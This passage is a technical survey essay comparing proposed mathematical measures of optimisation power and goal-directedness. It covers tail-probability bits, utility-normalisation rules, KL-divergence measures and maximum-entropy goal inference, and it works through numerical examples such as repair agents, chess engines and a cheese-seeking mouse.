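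In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair adds that he works with deterministic systems, which follow a single trajectory and involve no gambles. In his view, gradient descent just moves downhill, and natural selection just produces random mutations, some of which die out. One participant wonders whether weights might still describe such systems. If a ball rolling down a hill gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one and ten times as often as in a small one, the frequencies look rather like a utility function. The participant also recognises that it is circular to infer a utility function from a system's typical behaviour and then use it to measure how well the system behaves.

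*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) argues that an ordering of states is not enough when a comparison involves several moments or several possible results. If two agents each pass through a hundred states, comparing their final states requires someone to choose a deadline. One can't average the states' ranks, because they are only ordinal. One can compare the agents' best, worst or median states, but comparing the best favours an agent that reaches a very good state once, and comparing the worst favours an agent that avoids very bad ones. One could also require each state to be at least as good as the one before, but that would disqualify a repair agent that takes a service offline for a minute to replace a faulty component.

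Altair responds, in a footnote to the essay, that he never adds up states over time, because the goodness of later states makes the goodness of earlier ones irrelevant. If an agent values having seen something, its memory of seeing it is part of the final state and raises that state's rank. This works if the ordering covers the whole system, including the agent's memory, but not if it covers only the agent's surroundings, as it usually does when an evaluator compares different agents on the same task.

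Chance is a more serious problem because an ordering often can't rank gambles, as the five states from A to E showed. But it can rank some of them. In the essay's example, one agent has an equal chance of reaching the best state or the third-best, and another reaches either the second-best or the fourth-best. If the second agent reaches the second-best state no more than half the time, the first is better whatever the utilities, because it is at least as likely to reach any given rank or higher. If the second agent reaches it nine times in ten, which agent is better depends on the utilities.

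Averaging the tail-probability scores gives an answer only by treating the scores as utilities. *Optimisation Measures*, a 2023 post by Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, gives an example in which this ranks the worse action higher. Three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. A safe action always leads to the middle outcome, and a gamble leads to the worst or the best with equal probability. The safe action has an expected utility of 3 and the gamble only 2. But the tail-probability scores of the outcomes are 0, 0.58 and 1.58 bits, so the safe action scores 0.58 and the gamble averages 0.79. This happens because the middle outcome is three quarters of the way from worst to best in utility but only 37% of the way in bits.

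The result looks even stranger after subtracting the default's own average of 0.72 bits, the correction that stops an idle agent from getting credit. The safe action then scores −0.14 bits, although it raises expected utility above the default's 2.33, and the gamble scores +0.07 bits, although it lowers expected utility.

An ordering and a default distribution are therefore enough for Altair's purpose of describing how far one trajectory has moved up the ordering. But an unreliable agent's outcomes vary, and averaging over them requires a number for each outcome. If the evaluator doesn't take these numbers from the preferences, they will come from the default distribution, which has no connection with how much anyone values the outcomes.

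### Attempts to build utility into the formula

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* starts from the reasonable intuition that achieving the second-best of three outcomes should count for more if it is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. The essay replaces the share of default *probability* that lies in outcomes at least as good as the result with the share of default *utility* that comes from them. Utility has no natural zero, so each outcome's utility is measured from that of the worst. The score is minus the base-2 logarithm of the share. Suppose no repair, a partial repair and a full repair have utilities of 0, 3 and 4 and equal default probabilities. The full repair then accounts for 4/7 of the default utility and scores 0.81 bits. Changing the unit or the zero of utility does not affect the score.

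However, the formula does not match the intuition. The worst outcome contributes nothing to the total, so the outcomes from second-worst upwards always account for all of it. With three outcomes, the middle one therefore scores 0 bits whether it is nearly perfect or nearly worthless.

The score also depends on outcomes that can't happen. Suppose someone adds to the list an outcome in which the agent destroys the computer, with a utility of −1,000 and a probability of zero both by default and when the agent acts. The utilities above the worst become 1,000, 1,003 and 1,004, and the score of a full repair rises from 0.81 to 1.58 bits. As the imaginary outcome gets worse, the differences between the real outcomes become negligible, and the score approaches the ordinary tail-probability score. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* incorrectly says that such an addition can make the score arbitrarily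 low. The addition is still a problem, because one impossible catastrophe is enough to remove the influence of utility, which the formula was meant to include. A commenter suggests measuring utility from what would happen by default instead of from the worst outcome, but gains and losses relative to the default's expected utility cancel out, so calculating the share would require dividing by zero.

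John Wentworth, another researcher in this area, uses a result from coding theory. An efficient code gives short codewords to probable messages. Wentworth turns a utility function *u* into a probability distribution by giving each outcome *x* a probability proportional to 2 to the power *u*(*x*), so better outcomes are more probable and get shorter codewords. The average length of the codewords for an agent's actual results is called the cross-entropy, and here it works out as

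cross-entropy = constant − expected utility

The constant depends on the utility function and not on the agent, so maximising expected utility is the same as making the world's description in this code as short as possible on average. But this equivalence doesn't provide a unit. If a repair has a utility of 1 and a failure 0, an agent that always succeeds saves 1 bit compared with one that always fails. With utilities of 300 and 0, which represent the same preferences, it saves 300 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that these "bits" are just units of utility.

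Altair tried to define optimisation through utility in 2012, before he settled on orderings. He wanted a measure that was positive whenever expected utility was rising, and for which a constant amount of optimisation produced exponential growth, as a constant interest rate does. He therefore chose the relative rate of change, which is the rate at which expected utility rises divided by its current size. To compare an agent with a default, one would divide the gain in expected utility by the absolute value of the default's expected utility.

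Doubling all the utilities doesn't change this ratio, but adding a constant does. If an agent raises the chance of a repair from one in four to one in two, and a repair is worth 1 and a failure 0, the gain is 100%. If a repair is instead worth 11 and a failure 10, the same change raises expected utility from 10.25 to 10.5, a gain of 2.4%. If the constant makes the default's expected utility zero, the ratio is undefined. Growth rates make sense for money in a bank or the number of animals in a herd because those quantities have a true zero, which utility lacks.

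### Six conditions and what follows from them

After these failures, *Optimisation Measures* reverses the procedure. It writes down what a utility-based measure should do and works out which formulas would do it. The measure takes a default distribution *p*, an achieved distribution *q* and a utility function *u* on a finite list of outcomes, and gives a number. It should meet these conditions:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities never make the score jump (continuity).
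- Multiplying all the utilities by a positive constant leaves the score unchanged (scale invariance).
- Adding a constant to all the utilities leaves it unchanged too (translation invariance).
- The score is zero if *q* has the same expected utility as *p*.
- For a given default, a higher expected utility always means a higher score (strict monotonicity).
- If an agent tosses a coin, fair or biased, to choose between two actions, its score is the average of the two actions' scores, weighted by the coin's probabilities (convex-linearity).

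Informally, the measure must also be "interesting and not weird". Sensitivity to imaginary catastrophes counts as weird. A measure is interesting if it leads to insights that would be hard to reach by thinking about utility directly.

The tail-probability measure meets the two invariance conditions because it uses only the order of the outcomes, and it meets convex-linearity because it is an average. It fails the others. It isn't monotonic, as the example of the safe action and the gamble showed, and it isn't continuous. If the worst of the three outcomes improves until its utility is 2.999, just below that of the middle one, the middle outcome still scores 0.58 bits, but its score drops to 0 when the two utilities are equal.

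A measure can meet all six conditions only if constant utility functions, which rank all outcomes equally, are excluded. Suppose an agent raises the chance of a repair from one in four to one in two, and the utility of a repair shrinks from 1 to 0.1, to 0.01 and on towards 0, while the utility of a failure stays at 0. By scale invariance, the score never changes. In the limit the two outcomes are equally good, so the expected utility is the same with and without the agent, and the score must be zero. By continuity, the score must then have been zero all along, which contradicts monotonicity. *Optimisation Measures* admits every utility function on the list of outcomes and adds only, in a footnote on continuity, that the list is finite, so it doesn't rule this case out. Excluding constant utility functions removes the contradiction and loses little, because a system that is indifferent to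 everything has no objective to optimise.

With that exclusion, the post's main result, Proposition 1, says that any measure meeting the six conditions is simply expected utility on some chosen scale. The proof begins with convex-linearity, which makes the score of *q* an average, under *q*, of some score *v*(*x*) for each outcome *x*. By monotonicity, *v* must rank gambles just as *u* does. Suppose that, by *u*, some outcome is exactly as good as a gamble with a 75% chance of the best outcome and a 25% chance of the worst. The outcome and the gamble must then also have the same average *v*, since otherwise a tiny improvement to one of them would put the pair in the wrong order. So an outcome that lies 75% of the way from worst to best in *u* lies 75% of the way in *v* as well. The same reasoning applies at any other percentage, which makes *v* a positive affine transformation of *u*. Finally,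 the default has to score zero, and this fixes the constant. The result is

score = (expected utility under *q* − expected utility under *p*) / *s*

Here *s* is a positive number that can depend on the default and the utility function but not on what the agent achieves. It must double when all the utilities double, and adding a constant to them must not change it.

*Optimisation Measures* calls this moderately strong evidence that a measure meeting the six conditions won't be interesting, but leaves open that a subtle choice of *s* could produce an interesting one. The post also raises the possibility that utility is already the right concept. A utility function directly measures how well things have gone, whereas a probability needed Shannon's formula to become a measure of information, so perhaps there is no similar formula to find here.

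### Choosing the scale

The post's example of a scale divides by the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes. This works only if the first outcome is better than the second. If they are equally good, the formula divides by zero, and if their order is reversed, improvements get negative scores. Dividing by the distance between the best and worst outcomes avoids both problems. A repair agent that raises the success rate from 25% to 60% then scores 0.35. But this brings back the imaginary catastrophe, which would increase the distance and shrink every score. It also requires a worst outcome, and some objectives have none when the list of outcomes is infinite. For example, a forecaster scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened can get an arbitrarily low score by being confidently wrong.

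One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that a measure that accounts for utility should not use bits, because utilities can follow any pattern across outcomes, so no logarithm of a probability will track them smoothly. The commenter suggests two measures that are linear in utility. One is the improvement measured in standard deviations of utility under the default, and the repair agent scores 0.81 on it. The other is the improvement as a fraction of the greatest improvement possible, and the agent scores 0.47.

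Both suggestions are instances of the formula in Proposition 1, with different values of *s*. The standard deviation has the advantage that outcomes with zero probability don't affect it, but it fails if the default always leads to equally good outcomes, since it is then zero. The fraction of the possible improvement seems more natural for strong systems that come close to the maximum, but it needs a best outcome, and an imaginary wonderful outcome would distort it. The choice of scale doesn't affect which of two agents scores higher on the same task with the same default, because every such scale ranks them by expected utility, but it does matter when the tasks differ.

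### Giving up one of the conditions

A commenter on *Optimisation Measures* is puzzled by two conditions on the list, the zero condition and monotonicity. The commenter imagines someone who wants to maximise expected income and could either take a menial job or rob someone at gunpoint and get away with it. The job pays more, but the commenter asks why the robbery should count as less optimisation. The respondent accepts that optimisation power could reasonably describe how difficult a state of affairs is to achieve, but adds that one might want to give credit only for *useful* optimisation, since a difficult robbery that pays badly isn't very impressive when the goal is to make money.

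This is the same disagreement Armstrong had with his commenters, but with the sides reversed. Armstrong wanted the measure to reflect how good a result is, and the robbery example suggests that it should reflect how hard the result was to get. One formula cannot measure both when they differ. The conditions in *Optimisation Measures* favour measuring how good a result is, so it isn't surprising that they lead to expected utility.

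The post's preferred option is to drop convex-linearity. Without it, a score applies only to a whole distribution of results, and individual outcomes have no scores to average. The post compares this to having entropy, the average information of a source, without a concept of the information in a single message. That loss seems tolerable unless one wants to keep the parallel with Shannon's information theory.

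In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a commenter proposed a simple measure of this kind, based on how rare the agent's *expected* utility is under the default distribution. If utility is normally distributed by default and the agent's expected utility is one standard deviation above average, the default chance of doing at least that well is about 16%, or roughly 2.7 bits. The commenter withdrew the proposal too soon, after someone objected that it is just Yudkowsky's measure and uses only the order of the outcomes. The two measures are the same if the agent's result is certain, but they differ for gambles, because where the expected utility falls among the outcomes depends on the utilities. With utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the safe action and the gamble both score 0.58 bits. If the best outcome is worth 10 instead of 4, the gamble's expected utility is 5. Only the best outcome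 is worth at least that much, so the gamble's score rises to 1.58 bits, while the safe action's stays at 0.58. The measure is crude when there are only a few outcomes, since it moves in jumps, but it never gives a higher score to the option with lower expected utility.

### The least disturbance that would do as well

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who studies idealised agents, suggested the measure that *Optimisation Measures* favours. It is based on *disturbance*, which is how much an action changes the world, regardless of any goal. In 2012, Armstrong similarly proposed taking measures designed to limit an AI system's impact and using them instead to look for large departures from the status quo. Disturbance alone would give a vandal a high score, so Garrabrant defines the amount of optimisation as the least disturbance that would achieve an expected utility at least as high as the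 agent's.

*Optimisation Measures* uses KL divergence to measure the disturbance to the default distribution *p*. The score is the smallest value of the sum, over all outcomes *x*, of *p*(*x*) log₂(*p*(*x*)/*r*(*x*)), where *r* can be any distribution with an expected utility at least as high as that of the distribution the agent achieved. When the only outcomes are success and failure, the achieved distribution itself gives the smallest value, so raising the chance of success from one in four to one in two scores 0.19 bits.

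The search for an alternative distribution closer to the default matters when there are more outcomes. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default, and the safe action always produces the middle one, for an expected utility of 3. A distribution that gives the outcomes probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, from worst to best, has the same expected utility and is much closer to the default. Its divergence is 0.14 bits, so the safe action scores 0.14. The other changes the safe action made, such as ruling out the best outcome, were not needed to reach that expected utility.

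If the agent lowers expected utility, the post defines its score as minus the least disturbance needed to get from the achieved distribution back to one as good as the default. The gamble scores −0.02. Both signs are now right, unlike under the corrected tail-probability measure. An agent that prevents every repair when a quarter would otherwise succeed scores −0.42. This score treats the harm as collateral damage. For deliberate sabotage, the post suggests measuring the least disturbance needed to do at least as badly, which is infinite in this case.

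The measure meets every condition except convex-linearity. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin and either does nothing, leaving the chance of success at one in four, or takes an action that raises it to three in four. Doing nothing scores 0 bits and the action scores 0.79, so convex-linearity would require the mixture to score their average, 0.40. But the agent's overall chance of success is one half, which scores only 0.19. The post suggests replacing linearity with convexity, which allows a mixture to score less than the average but never more. Garrabrant's measure satisfies this for improvements.

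A worse problem is that the KL divergence, with the default distribution first, grows without limit as the chance of success approaches 100%. This happens because the default gave failure some probability, while the new distribution gives it a probability approaching zero. An agent that always succeeds scores infinity whether the default chance of success was one in two or one in a million, so the measure can't distinguish between perfect agents. Putting the new distribution first solves this. Certain success is then worth 2 bits if the default chance was one in four and about 20 bits if it was one in a million, the same as in the tail-probability measure.

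*Optimisation Measures* calls the proposal "not obviously weird", but it fails a version of the test that counted against the share of utility. If we add an imaginary outcome with a utility of one million and a default probability of zero, moving one four-millionth of the probability to it raises expected utility by a quarter. Raising the chance of a success worth 1 from one in four to one in two gives the same gain. The move produces a divergence of less than a millionth of a bit, so the agent's score falls from 0.19 bits to almost zero. Reversing the divergence blocks this example, because putting any probability on an outcome that the default rules out then makes the divergence infinite. It offers little protection if the default gives the added outcome even a tiny probability. If that probability were one in 2 to the power 1,000, the agent's score would still be no more than about 0.0002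 bits. One could reply that a tiny chance of an enormous gain really is as good as a moderate chance of a small one, and that expected utility is to blame, but the score would still depend mostly on a possibility that had nothing to do with the agent.

### Ranking policies

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, applies the tail-probability formula to policies instead of outcomes. A policy is a complete rule for what to do in every situation the agent might meet. Her measure compares the agent's policy with a random policy that has the same body, tools and surroundings. The score is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the random policy's expected utility would be at least as high as that of the agent's policy.

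The measure uses utility only to rank policies, so utility's unit and zero point don't matter. Unlike an ordering of outcomes, this ranking accounts for chance. If the safe action and the gamble are the only policies and are equally likely, the safe action scores 1 bit and the gamble scores 0. Random policies are also a better default for measuring skill than the agent's absence. The hiker who unzips a rucksack and takes out a taco scored 20 bits when the alternative was a desert without the hiker. If one random policy in eight would also have opened the bag, the hiker scores only 3 bits. But the village idiot with the bank password still scores highly, because very few random policies would type it.

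The score depends heavily on how the random policies are drawn. Kosoy gives more probability to policies that a short computer program can produce. The agent's own policy could be drawn too, so the agent's score can't be much higher than the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces that policy. On this measure, a system scores well if no simpler program would have achieved as good an outcome.

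Kosoy also uses the score to judge how far something is an agent, subtracting from it the length of the shortest program that computes the utility function. Without this penalty, a table would score very highly on the goal of being exactly that table. Describing that goal takes about as many bits as describing what the table does, so the subtraction leaves the table with a score of roughly zero. An effective agent with a simple goal keeps most of its score. An evaluator could at best estimate Kosoy's scores, because no general method can compute the length of the shortest program, and one would also have to know how every alternative policy would have fared.

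*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) takes a more practical approach, giving algorithms for computing its measure and testing them in small-scale experiments. For a known utility function, the measure is how much better one can predict an agent's decisions by assuming that it pursues that utility to some degree and is otherwise as random as possible than by assuming that it picks every option with equal probability. Rescaling the utility function does not change the score. If an agent faces one decision with a right and a wrong option, always choosing the right one scores 1 bit and choosing at random scores 0.

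An agent that always chooses the wrong option also scores 1 bit, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the utility function. By design, then, a higher score need not mean a better result. This suits the measure to detecting goals, since a powerful AI system working against human values is as closely tied to those values as one that serves them. But it also means that MacDermott and his colleagues are measuring a different quantity from the one the six conditions describe.

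### Adding up successive steps

Shannon required the information in two independent events to be the sum of the information in each, but none of the six conditions is an equivalent requirement for optimisation. *Optimisation Measures* considers something similar the most promising direction for further work but doesn't develop it. For successive steps, the condition would require the score for an action that takes the world from distribution *p*₁ to *p*₂ and the score for another that takes it from *p*₂ to *p*₃ to add up to the score for going directly from *p*₁ to *p*₃.

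Altair's relative optimisation adds up along a single trajectory because it is the difference between the scores of two states, so the intermediate states cancel out, provided that he uses the same default distribution throughout. The tail-probability measure adds up less reliably across independent tasks. Suppose a machine works on two puzzles, each with eight equally likely states worth 1 to 8 points, and leaves both in the second-best state. Each result scores 2 bits. But if joint results are ranked by total points, 6 of the 64 possible pairs are worth at least 14 points, so the joint result scores about 3.4 bits instead of 4.

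Garrabrant's measure greatly undercounts improvement made in successive steps. Raising the chance of success from 25% to 50% scores 0.19 bits, and raising it from 50% to 75% scores 0.21, for a total of 0.40, but going straight from 25% to 75% scores 0.79. Smaller steps make the discrepancy larger. If an agent goes from 25% to 50% one percentage point at a time, and an evaluator scores each step separately, the total is only about 0.008 bits. A system that improves gradually would get almost no credit, even though it ends up at the same level as one that improves suddenly.

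If we add the condition for successive steps to the other six, the scores for two steps in the formula from Proposition 1 must add up. They do so only if *s* is the same at every starting point, so *s* cannot depend on the default distribution. This rules out the standard deviation and the fraction of the possible improvement. The distance between the best and worst outcomes still qualifies, but it counts outcomes however improbable they are. Any other scale that qualifies has the same weakness for at least some utility functions, because a scale that does not depend on the default distribution cannot reflect whether an outcome is likely or impossible.

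Dropping convex-linearity again makes room for alternatives. One such measure counts how often the agent halves the gap between the current expected utility and the best possible. If a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, going from a success rate of 1/4 to 5/8 halves the gap and scores 1 bit. Going on to 13/16 halves it again, for a total of 2 bits regardless of the number of steps. The score doesn't depend on the unit or zero point of utility, and it always increases with expected utility. But perfect success scores infinity from any starting point, and everyone has to agree on what the best possible outcome is.

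## Comparing systems whose objectives differ or are unknown

Proposition 1 divides an agent's gain in expected utility by a scale *s*, which can differ between utility functions. When two agents share a utility function and a default, the choice of *s* can't change which of them scores higher. A chess engine and a repair agent share neither. Suppose the engine raises its expected utility by 0.4 and the repair agent raises its own by 0.3. Multiplying all the repair agent's utilities by 1,000 makes its gain 300, although it repairs the same faults and would make the same choice between any two gambles. The repair agent now has the larger gain, but the new utilities describe it no more accurately than the old ones. Comparing the two gains is therefore meaningful only with a rule for converting the repair agent's units of utility into the engine's.

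Comparing one person's gain in utility with another's requires a common unit but not a common zero. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, sorts statements about several people's utilities by which changes of scale leave them unchanged. Adding a different constant to each person's utilities doesn't change the ratio of one person's gain to another's, but multiplying them by different constants does. Biologists have a common unit when they count offspring.

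### Why behaviour does not supply the unit

Economists have long argued about the same problem for people. In a passage quoted by Levy and Peart (2016), William Stanley Jevons supposes that one mind is a thousand times more sensitive than another. He concludes that nobody could ever discover the difference if the ratio were the same for every kind of feeling. Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that introspection doesn't help either, because people can observe only their own minds. He concluded, as quoted by List, that "there is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people."

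Robbins's obstacle to comparing utilities remains for AI systems, even when a programmer can read the utilities stored in an engine's files. The engine would choose the same moves if every stored number were a thousand times larger, so the scale of those numbers is arbitrary.

Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends such comparisons but agrees that choices are of limited use in making them. An individual's choices between gambles reveal the relative sizes of its own utility differences. For example, if a repair agent prefers a coin toss between a full repair and no repair to a guaranteed partial repair, then it values going from partial to full repair more than going from no repair to partial. These gambles don't involve the chess engine's utilities, so they provide no information about the engine's unit of utility.

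Harsanyi's solution is an "extended utility function" that is the same for everyone. It takes a person's resources, together with the genetic make-up, education and experience that shape their tastes, and gives their utility. We know little about this function, so our comparisons are often wrong, but he argues that a judgement can be mistaken without being meaningless. This reply is reasonable where people share a psychology, but it doesn't apply to the engine and the agent, because no known psychological law determines the utility of a won game for a search program.

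List takes a middle position, arguing that the evidence never settles a comparison but that one can still settle it non-arbitrarily, either by giving certain states moral significance or by assuming a fixed connection between utility and something observable. He compares this to translation, where several incompatible schemes can fit everything that the speakers of a language do, and people choose one by long-standing convention. The rules that follow are conventions of this sort. Each sets one difference in the first system's utility equal to one difference in the second's, which is enough to fix a common unit.

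### Range, spread and room for improvement

Suppose a won game is worth 1 to the engine and any other result 0. A stand-in would win half of the games, and the engine wins 90%. The repair agent works on difficult faults, of which an automatic update would remove 10%, and the agent removes 40%. Suppose also that the engine would give up at most 10 minutes of processor time per game to keep its advantage over the stand-in, while the agent would give up 30 minutes per fault. Four rules for the unit then give these scores:

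| What counts as one unit | Engine | Repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from worst to best outcome | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Standard deviation of utility by default | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Distance from the default's average to the best outcome | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| One minute of processor time | 10 | 30 |

The engine is ahead by the first and third rules, and the agent by the second and fourth.

Hausman (1995), in *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, gives an argument for the first rule. If two people are both at the bottom of their preference rankings, neither has any preferences satisfied, so neither can be better off than the other in that respect. The same holds for two people at the top. Each ranking must cover everything the person has ever conceived of, not just the options in one decision, which makes the rule very sensitive to remote possibilities. Suppose the repair agent's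 ranking includes the loss of a database, which is 99 units worse than a failed repair and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening whether or not the agent acts. The agent's score falls from 0.30 to 0.003 under the first rule and from 1.00 to 0.29 under the second. Even the second drop is large for a risk that the agent doesn't affect.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord defend the second rule in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. Their main concern is moral uncertainty. Someone unsure which moral theory is right must put the theories on one scale to weigh how strongly each favours an option. In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism in which value ranges from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. The range rule treats a lie under the theory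 forbidding it as being as bad as ten billion lives of agony are under the utilitarian theory, so Sophie must tell the truth to a murderer looking for her family.

They want equally probable theories to have equal influence. They treat a utility function over *n* options as a point with *n* coordinates. The functions that rate all options equally form a straight line through this space, and a theory on that line has no influence on any decision. They measure a theory's influence by its distance from the line. With ordinary (Euclidean) distance, this is the standard deviation of its utilities multiplied by √*n*, so equal influence requires equal standard deviations. Measuring distance by the largest difference in any coordinate leads back to the range rule. Adding up the absolute differences gives a third rule, based on the average distance from the median utility.

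A second argument concerns how much a tiny increase in the probability of one theory improves the resulting decisions by that theory's own standard. The improvement is the same for all theories only if their variances are equal. Together, the two arguments make a fair case for equalising variance, among rules of this type. But in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong concedes that his work with the same three philosophers failed in a certain sense, because it found no clear winner.

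The case is even weaker for comparing how hard different systems optimise. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord mention the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. Similarly, it isn't unfair to the chess engine to conclude that its objective involves lower stakes. Calculating a standard deviation also requires probabilities. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord use the decision-maker's probabilities for the options before any evidence comes in. For an AI system, the default distribution would provide these probabilities, so people who disagreed about the default would also disagree about the unit. The repair agent scores 1.00 partly because successful repairs are rare by default. If the update removed half of the faults and the agent removed 80%, the gain would still be 0.3, but the score would be 0.6.

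The number of attempts also affects the score. Over 100 independent games, the engine's total gain is 100 times larger but its standard deviation is only 10 times larger, so its score rises from 0.8 to 8. An evaluator who scored the engine on a 100-game match and the agent on a single fault would reverse the comparison in the second row of the table.

The third rule is a version of one that *Best utility normalisation method to date?* presents as appealing. That rule scales each utility function so that the difference in expected utility between its best policy and a random policy is one unit. Each utility function then has an equal chance to move the outcome away from what a random policy would produce. The post notes that it is hard to say what a random policy is. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord also object that the rule treats a utility function and its mirror image differently. Suppose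 nine of ten equally likely outcomes are worth 10 and the tenth is worth 0. The average is 9, so the best outcome is 1 point above it. If we turn the scale upside down, nine outcomes are worth 0 and one is worth 10, so the average is 1 and the best outcome is 9 points above it. The rule therefore counts a gain of one point on the first scale as much as a gain of nine points on the second, though the spread of utilities is identical.

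### Turning standard deviations into bits

The previous section described a commenter's proposal to score how rare an agent's expected utility is by default. This seems to connect standard deviations with bits. With a normal distribution, a gain of one standard deviation scores 2.65 bits. If that held in general, any gain in standard deviations could be converted into bits.

This conversion from standard deviations to bits holds only for the normal distribution. If all utilities between two limits are equally likely, the default chance of doing at least one standard deviation better than average is 21%, which gives a score of 2.2 bits. The discrepancy can be far greater when there are only two outcomes. The engine's stand-in wins half of its games, so a gain of one standard deviation means winning every game, which scores 1 bit. For a repair agent working on faults that disappear by default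 once in a thousand times, the same gain means repairing about 3.3% of them. Only a successful repair has a utility at least as high as that average, so the score is about 10 bits. A gain of one standard deviation always scores at least 1 bit, because no distribution has more than half of its probability that far above the average, but the score has no upper limit.

Even with a normal distribution, bits don't grow in proportion to standard deviations. A gain of two standard deviations scores about 5.5 bits, more than twice the 2.65 bits for a gain of one. The conversion is most useful when utility is the sum of many small independent contributions, such as points over a long season, because such sums are approximately normal.

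### A resource as a measuring stick

The fourth rule doesn't use the outcomes' probabilities. Wentworth calls a resource such as money or energy a "measuring stick of utility" if more of it is always better and amounts of it add up. Such a resource can show whether a system has consistent preferences. If someone pays a dollar to exchange one pizza topping for a second, a dollar to exchange the second for a third, and a dollar to exchange the third for the first, they end up with the original topping and three dollars less. They can't be maximising any utility function that depends only on the topping and money, and rises with money.

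We can then measure how much a system values an outcome by the largest amount of the resource it would give up to get that outcome. This is an example of List's second method, which relies on a fixed connection between utility and something observable. The argument for using such a resource to compare systems is that money, energy and computation help with a very wide range of goals, so most capable systems should have a use for them.

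Two systems can both value a resource without valuing it equally. Suppose two copies of a repair agent achieve the same results, and each values its improvement as much as a doubling of its processor time. The copy with 100 hours would give up 50 for the improvement, while the copy with 10 would give up only 5. Measured in hours, the first seems to have gained ten times as much, although the copies differ only in how much processor time they have. One can correct for this by working out how each system's utility rises with the resource, but this replaces hours with each system's own utility, which brings back the problem of arbitrary units.

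The choice of resource can also reverse the ranking. The repair agent gives up three times as much processor time as the engine, but if electricity is four times as useful to the agent as to the engine, relative to processor time, the engine would give up more electricity. If both systems could exchange the two resources at the same market price, the conflict would disappear, at least for small amounts, because each would trade until the resources' relative usefulness matched the price, but many AI systems do not trade. Wentworth also acknowledges that it is an open problem how to recognise a resource in an unfamiliar environment where nobody already knows what is valuable.

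### Inferring the objective from behaviour

The comparisons so far have assumed that someone knows what each system is trying to achieve, but often only its behaviour is available. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, MacDermott and colleagues' measure of how well a utility function predicts an agent's decisions, can also be used in this case. They start with a causal model, a diagram of the relevant variables with arrows showing what influences what. They then choose one or more variables as decisions and others as possible targets.

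In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Reaching the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. For every level of success that a mouse could have, they construct the most random policy with that level, so that the model assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its interest in cheese. With a single decision, each of these policies chooses an option *d* with a probability proportional to

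exp(*β* × expected utility of *d*)

The number *β* is called the rationality parameter. At zero, all options are equally likely. As it rises, better options become more probable, and a negative *β* favours worse ones. A policy's accuracy is the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the option the mouse actually chose. The score is the accuracy of the policy that predicts the mouse best, minus the accuracy of predicting that all options are equally likely. The best *β* for this mouse is about 0.69, and the score is 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 1 bit, which is the limit approached as *β* grows, because no finite *β* predicts that mouse perfectly.

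*β* itself is not a suitable measure of how strongly a system optimises, because it depends on the unit of utility. Doubling the utilities halves the best *β* but leaves the predictions unchanged. MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying the utilities by any nonzero constant, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the score, because the score uses only the predictions. By contrast, an older method that fixes *β* at 1 gives a mouse a higher score for goal-directedness towards the same cheese if the cheese's utility is written with larger numbers.

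The paper also proves that the score is zero when the agent's decisions can't affect its utility, and that it always lies between zero and a maximum, which is the sum of the logarithms of the number of options available at each decision. A policy that chooses every option with equal probability scores zero, and one that is uniquely best or uniquely worst reaches the maximum.

This ceiling makes comparisons between tasks difficult. A chess position with 32 legal moves and a single best one allows at most 5 bits, so 40 such positions allow at most 200. A repair agent that makes ten choices, each between four possible repairs, can score at most 20 bits. MacDermott and his colleagues interpret the score as how much evidence there is for a goal, and a longer task with more options does offer more opportunity to collect it.

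Dividing by the maximum score doesn't solve the problem, because the maximum depends on how the evaluator lists the options. The mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time scores 28% of the maximum when the evaluator lists one wrong option. If the evaluator distinguishes seven wrong options, the maximum is 3 bits and the same mouse scores 1.72 bits, or 57%.

If the utility function is unknown, one searches for the function of the target variables that best predicts the behaviour. For the mouse, the invariances leave only three possibilities: preferring cheese, preferring no cheese, and being indifferent. In larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust it together with *β* by gradient ascent. The search may miss the best function, so the result is only a lower bound. The method also requires running different policies in the environment,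 so a record of past behaviour is not enough.

The researchers tested the method in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top row. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, while a wind blows it one square too far towards the cliff 30% of the time. Reaching the goal is worth 10, falling off the cliff −10 and being on any other square −1. In the first experiment, they made the agent act at random in between 10% and 90% of its steps. As the proportion of random steps increased, the score fell towards zero, both for the true utility function and for the best one the network could find.

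In the second experiment, the agent always followed the best policy, but the goal region grew from one square to four. Its score for the true goal fell as the task became easier, because more policies would have done well and success was weaker evidence of a goal. Its score for the inferred goal stayed high because the agent went to the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that valued only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true one. An agent can therefore score higher for an inferred goal that it was never given than for its true goal.

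The choice of target variables affects the score just as much. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little. Kosoy addresses this by penalising complicated utility functions, whereas MacDermott and his colleagues exclude actions from the targets. They also prove that if an agent affects a distant target only through certain intermediate variables, its score for those variables is at least as high as its score for the target. For example, if a repair agent affects customers only through the program's files, its score for the files can't be lower than its score for customer satisfaction. Scoring one agent on files and another on customer satisfaction would therefore favour the first.

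### Goal-directed and powerful

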